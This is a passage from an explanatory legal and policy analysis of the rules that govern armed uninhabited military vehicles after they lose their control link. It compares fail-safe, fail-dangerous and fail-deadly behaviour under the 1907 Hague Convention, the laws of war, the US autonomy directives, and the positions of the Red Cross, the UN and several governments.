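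Another proposal would make link loss less common. Shugart wants the United States and China to avoid jamming the control links of uninhabited vessels. He found nothing against such jamming in their 2014 agreement on safe behaviour between their ships and aircraft. He also wants both countries to keep nuclear weapons off uninhabited vehicles. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* calls for a wider "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" while military AI is still new enough for rules to influence it.

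Such agreements have a mixed record. India and China agreed to limit weapons along their border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes starting in 2020, though with fists and clubs instead of guns. Shugart's proposals would let either side suspend all the measures except the nuclear ban at any time, and his exercises suggested the measures might not hold in a full-blown crisis.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports his view that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refuses. This makes sense for link loss, because a state that keeps its armed vehicles out of a disputed strait removes the risk that one will start a war there by mistake, whether or not its rival does the same. It also gives up the chance to use those vehicles if the rival attacks first, so the case for acting alone is strongest where crewed ships or aircraft are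 close enough to respond.

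## What do law and military policy require after contact is lost?

No treaty seems to deal specifically with an armed uninhabited vehicle that has lost its link. The closest rule is in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which covers torpedoes and contact mines (mines that explode when a ship touches them). Governments adopted it in response to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when some of the mines that both navies had laid at sea drifted away and sank neutral merchant ships.

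### Mines and torpedoes in 1907

The Convention's first article forbids navies to use:

- drifting contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them
- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark.

The torpedo provision is closest to Scharre's fail-safe rule. A crew aims a torpedo at one ship, and a torpedo that misses must not remain a danger to other ships.

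The Convention allows an anchored mine to stay live with nobody watching it and to sink whatever touches it. The navy that laid the mine must do its utmost to make it harmless within a limited time. If nobody is watching the mine any longer, the navy must also warn shipping about the danger area as soon as the military situation permits. So the Convention does not forbid weapons that strike without a human choosing the target, but it is much stricter about those that move around.

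An uninhabited vehicle moves, so under the fail-deadly rule it most resembles a drifting mine. But if governments copied the one-hour limit for mines, it would do little to confine an aircraft. In an hour, a mine in a 2-knot current drifts 3.7 km, so it must be somewhere within about 43 square km. An aircraft flying at 250 km/h could be anywhere within about 196,000 square km. To keep the aircraft within 3.7 km, the limit would have to be 53 seconds.

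The provision for anchored mines is easier to adapt. A mine must become harmless when it leaves the place where the navy put it, and planners could likewise require a vehicle to make its weapons safe when it leaves its assigned area.

The Convention's legal scope is narrow. It does not cover aircraft, and its wording does not cover mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise. It also applies only if every country in the war is a party to it, and Russia is not. Naval lawyers repeated the one-hour limit for drifting mines in the San Remo Manual of 1994, which is influential but not binding.

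Governments applied the same idea to land mines in 1996, this time with numerical limits. Under an amended protocol to the UN's weapons convention, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A similar standard for uninhabited vehicles could limit the chance that a vehicle keeps attacking after its approval expires, and testers could measure that chance.

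### The laws of war when nobody can call off the attack

The general laws of war apply to every weapon, including one that has lost contact. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main rules. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its basic rules as customary law.

**Distinction** requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. **Precautions** include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians.

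These duties fall on people, who can't carry them out for a vehicle after losing contact with it and so have to do so beforehand. A commander therefore has to judge the attack as it will be when the weapon arrives. Suppose planners expect two civilians on a bridge at 4 a.m. and 40 at 8 a.m. The commander approves a strike for 4 a.m., but the vehicle loses its link, circles for four hours while trying to restore contact, and then attacks. It hits the approved target, but the commander never judged an attack with 40 civilians expected on the bridge.

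The Protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. After the link is lost, someone at headquarters may learn of a reason to stop the attack but be unable to send the order to the vehicle.

This does not make every such weapon unlawful. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and most lawyers read the duty as applying to people who are able to act. But a shell is usually in the air for a minute or two, while an uninhabited aircraft might be out of contact for hours. Commanders also have a duty to choose means of attack that reduce civilian harm. If two vehicles would do the job equally well and operators can recall only one, the commander has a strong legal reason to send that one. By the same reasoning, a force that deliberately cuts the link to keep hackers out should be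 able to explain why a protected link would not have been enough.

#### One attack or many?

Under the fail-deadly rule, lawyers also have to decide what counts as "the attack". Suppose a vehicle is authorized to destroy ten radars spread over a wide area. Nine stand alone, and the tenth is beside a school where a strike would probably kill 30 children. If the launch is one attack on ten radars, the expected harm averages 3 deaths per radar, which a commander might consider acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, the tenth is almost certainly unlawful.

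The second reading seems better, because averaging would let the safe strikes offset a terrible one. The Protocol gives this reading some support, since it forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. But if each strike is a separate attack, no person judges whether any particular strike is proportionate. The commander can only set limits beforehand that make an excessive strike very unlikely, for instance by marking every known school as off limits.

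Software that chooses targets must also allow for doubt and surrender. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, and to spare anyone who clearly intends to surrender. A vehicle would not meet the first requirement if it fired whenever its software rated a target as slightly more likely to be military than civilian.

Return fire under the fail-dangerous rule has to meet the same tests as a planned strike, even if it is called self-defence, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence".

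### The American rule of 2012

The United States used to have a rule specifically for lost contact. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uninhabited vehicles so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

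Under that rule, the aircraft in the earlier example could destroy the approved radar but could not attack the missile launcher, even to return fire, because it would then be selecting a target itself. It could, however, jam the launcher's missile, because a separate paragraph allowed autonomous weapons to use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic attack, against equipment.

The 2012 rule is almost exactly the fail-safe rule, which is not surprising, because Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive. It differs slightly in that it also applied when communications were only degraded. An operator could still approve a new target over a slow link, because the operator would then have selected it.

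The rule was a condition for using the ordinary approval process, although it sounded absolute. Under another paragraph, a weapon that did not meet the condition could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense made administrative changes to the directive in May 2017 but did not change the rule.

### What happened to the rule in 2023

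The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the old directive and dropped its sentence on lost communications. The new paragraph on semi-autonomous weapons does not mention link loss, and the rule does not appear elsewhere in the directive. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged.

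That description is defensible, because other parts of the 2023 text have much the same effect as the old sentence. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected, whether or not its link works. A vehicle that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the Department of Defense requires senior approval for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The drafters may have thought the old sentence was redundant.

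In 2012 the Department also required a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe that matched the commander's intentions. The 2023 text adds geographic and other operational limits, which matter more once nobody can redirect the vehicle.

Even so, the 2012 sentence gave engineers a simple, useful test that the 2023 text does not. They could cut the link, put an unlisted target in front of the vehicle, and see whether it attacked. The 2023 text lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes of "failure", and tells designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It explains that this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

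The Department has therefore declined to make halting every attack the default, and has replaced a yes-or-no test with a judgement about acceptable risk. If a commander wanted the vehicle to attack any missile launcher it met, a correct attack on one would not be an unintended engagement, so the duty to prevent failures would not rule it out.

### Does the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles cover link loss?

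In 2012, the Department of Defense exempted supervised weapons from senior review only if they defended bases or vehicles with people in them. In 2023, it also exempted operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel" targets (equipment rather than people) to defend uninhabited vehicles on operations.

The clause on uninhabited vehicles is worded more loosely than the one on crewed vehicles. A weapon that protects a crewed ship qualifies only for "local defense", to intercept attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The clause on uninhabited vehicles has neither limit. On its face, it could cover firing at a launcher 20 km away as well as at the missile, which gives some support to Kallenborn's worry about how much "defending" might include.

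However, the exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons, which the glossary defines as those designed to let operators step in and end an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", before the damage becomes unacceptable. The listed causes of failure include jamming and degraded communications. If operators can stop a weapon only through a link that an enemy can jam, the design doesn't seem to meet this definition, unless the weapon stops by itself.

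A defender of the exemption could answer that the definition concerns what the weapon is designed to do, not whether somebody can always reach it. On that reading, a ship's gun is still a supervised weapon if its operator faints. The defender could also argue that if the vehicle may fire only twice, and only at interceptors with nobody aboard, the damage might never become unacceptable.

These points are reasonable when a link drops out for a few seconds, but much weaker when commanders plan for the vehicle to keep defending itself after it loses contact. The exemption depends on how the Department intends to use the weapon, and an order to keep firing without a link is a plan to use it without supervision. On this reading, the exemption applies only while the vehicle is in contact. After losing contact, the vehicle must rely on jamming and dodging unless it has senior approval to do more.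 The Department does not address the case directly, so its lawyers might see it differently.

The rules for jamming are simpler, because the Department of Defense exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, whether or not an operator is watching. This exemption covers most of what a vehicle may do to defend itself under the fail-safe rule. It probably wouldn't cover a boat that drove off boarders with a painfully loud sound, because the boat would be using force against people.

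### Senior review is not a ban

Neither version of the directive bans the fail-deadly rule, and a weapon that needs senior approval can still be allowed. The 2023 text sets out the following process for a new weapon.

1. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and of research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design. They must confirm, for example, that it allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", stays within the commander's limits on time and place, and takes account of risks to things that are not targets.
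2. Engineers build and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.
3. Before fielding, the head of acquisition takes the place of the head of research, and the three officials check the test results, the training and a full legal review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive this process if there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 wording, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 wording drops that exception, though another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

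How hard it would be for a fail-deadly vehicle to pass review depends largely on what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgement. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting. Reviewers could accept an uninhabited submarine that hunts alone in a closed patrol area, but reject the same software in an aircraft over a city.

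The reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If a vehicle loses contact, engineers may have to wait until it returns to reprogram it.

A later version must go through the review again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures are substantially different and it falls outside what the officials approved. Regional commanders also need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exemptions. So a commander should not be allowed to turn an approved fail-safe vehicle into a fail-deadly one by changing a setting, even if the software makes it possible.

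Outsiders can't easily tell whether this works. The Pentagon would not say much about the reviews it had held, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security thought the directive could naturally be read to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous weapons for attack. It knew of no report to the contrary, but it also found no official statement that none are in use. It said Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

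The directive does not apply to mines. A weapon that waits on the seabed and releases a torpedo at a passing submarine may therefore be exempt from the review if the Navy classes it as a mine, while an uninhabited submarine that carries the same torpedo and selects its targets in the same way would need approval. As in 1907, the rules are looser for a weapon that stays in one place than for one that moves.

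### The 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive, but the 2023 text still seemed to be the latest public version in early December.

The Pentagon may have changed its policy without publishing the change. The memorandum called for a classified annex. In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting instructions without telling the public, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.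 The official was describing current systems, so both accounts may be accurate. But humans can monitor the future systems only while the link works, so using them would make the rule for lost contact more important.

The memorandum does not mention link loss, and two of its requirements favour opposite responses to it. The White House wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Operators can do neither once they lose contact, so this requirement favours a vehicle that does very little by itself. But the White House also wants to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. If a vehicle halts all attacks when it loses contact, an enemy can disable it for that mission by jamming it, so this requirement favours a vehicle that fights on.

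The second requirement seems aimed mainly at suppliers, since the memorandum gives contract clauses as one way to meet it. It is hard to read it as an instruction to adopt the fail-deadly rule. The fail-safe rule satisfies both requirements fairly well, because jamming does not stop the planned strike and the vehicle does only what a person has approved.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more uninhabited vehicles. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for them is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones it describes include robotics careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not rules for vehicles that lose contact. Those rules could come later or in another document. A large force would still do better to settle them before it buys the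 software, because they affect what engineers have to build and test.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, proposed new treaty rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For all others, the rules would limit the types of target, the time, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present. They would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

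This last condition is the hardest to meet after link loss. Read strictly, it excludes both the fail-dangerous and fail-deadly rules, because nobody can intervene. It may also affect the fail-safe rule, since the Committee's broad definition of autonomous weapons can include a vehicle that uses its own sensors to find an approved radar. Read more loosely, the condition allows tight limits on time and place to partly make up for the missing supervision. The Committee does not propose to ban all weapons that people cannot recall, but under either reading there would need to be a good reason to let a vehicle keep attacking for hours without a link.

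Governments have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose protocol set the failure rates for land mines. They decide by consensus, so one objector can block an agreement. In 2023 an expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operations. The group did not specify what should happen when the link fails, but these limits would still apply after a failure if engineers had built them into the vehicle.

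Drafts from the following two years were attempts to go further. One from November 2024 describes lethal autonomous weapons as those that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in these tasks. Because of the word "or", the draft might cover all three rules, since a vehicle that follows the fail-safe rule may have to identify its target even though it does not select it.

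In July 2026 Just Security reported only modest progress, partly because governments still disagreed about the definition. They had not agreed on the binding treaty that the UN wanted by 2026. The convention's review conference was due that November, and its decisions may have changed the situation. Any new treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

### Other governments

Few governments have published a rule for link loss, but some have taken positions that depend on whether a human can stop the weapon.

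China told the UN talks in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons are always under human control and that people can suspend them at any time. A vehicle out of contact does not meet that standard. But China's category of unacceptable weapons is very narrow. It describes them by five features, which include being impossible to stop once started, killing regardless of the target, and learning in ways that go beyond what humans expect. A well-tested vehicle under the fail-deadly rule would have the first feature, at least for a while, but not the other two. It would be neither acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, so the policy leaves China free to build one.

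Two Dutch advisory bodies took almost the opposite approach in 2015. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching set criteria after a human has decided to deploy it, on the understanding that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. They did not think this made the weapon unlawful. In their view, people could have meaningful control when they set the criteria and decided to deploy the weapon. This view fits a short flight against a known kind of target quite well, but it fits a long patrol less well because the deployment decision may be a day old when the vehicle fires.

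More than 50 governments have also endorsed a 2023 American-led political declaration on military AI. It calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and it doesn't specify who or what should deactivate them. Once the link is lost, only the vehicle can deactivate itself, so engineers would have to build in an independent check like the "deterministic checkpoints" in the Pentagon's safety guide.

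### How the instruments apply to each rule

Most of these texts do not use Scharre's categories, so the entries below are interpretations.

| Instrument | Fail-safe | Fail-dangerous | Fail-deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907), by analogy | Fits, if the vehicle becomes harmless after its attack | No close equivalent | Fits only for a very short time or in a fixed place |
| General laws of war | Lawful if the commander's judgement still holds when the weapon arrives | Lawful if each defensive shot meets the tests for any other attack | Lawful only if limits set beforehand make unlawful strikes very unlikely |
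| US directive, 2012 | Ordinary approval | Senior approval | Senior approval |
| US directive, 2023 | Ordinary approval | Probably senior approval | Senior approval |
| US memorandum, 2026 | Consistent with it | Not addressed | Hard to reconcile with "controllability" |
| Red Cross proposal, 2021 | Acceptable within limits | Doubtful, and banned against people | Doubtful, and banned against people |
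| UN expert group's report, 2023 | Limits when necessary | Limits when necessary | Limits when necessary |
| Chinese position, 2022 | Unclear | Not clearly acceptable or unacceptable | Not clearly acceptable or unacceptable |

The entries for the two American directives are the same apart from one "probably". An engineer could find the answer in a single sentence about lost communications in the 2012 directive, but since 2023 has had to work it out from the definitions of semi-autonomous weapons, operator supervision and failure. The Pentagon could fix this in its update by restoring the old sentence and adding one that states whether a vehicle may keep defending itself with lethal force after its supervisors lose contact.
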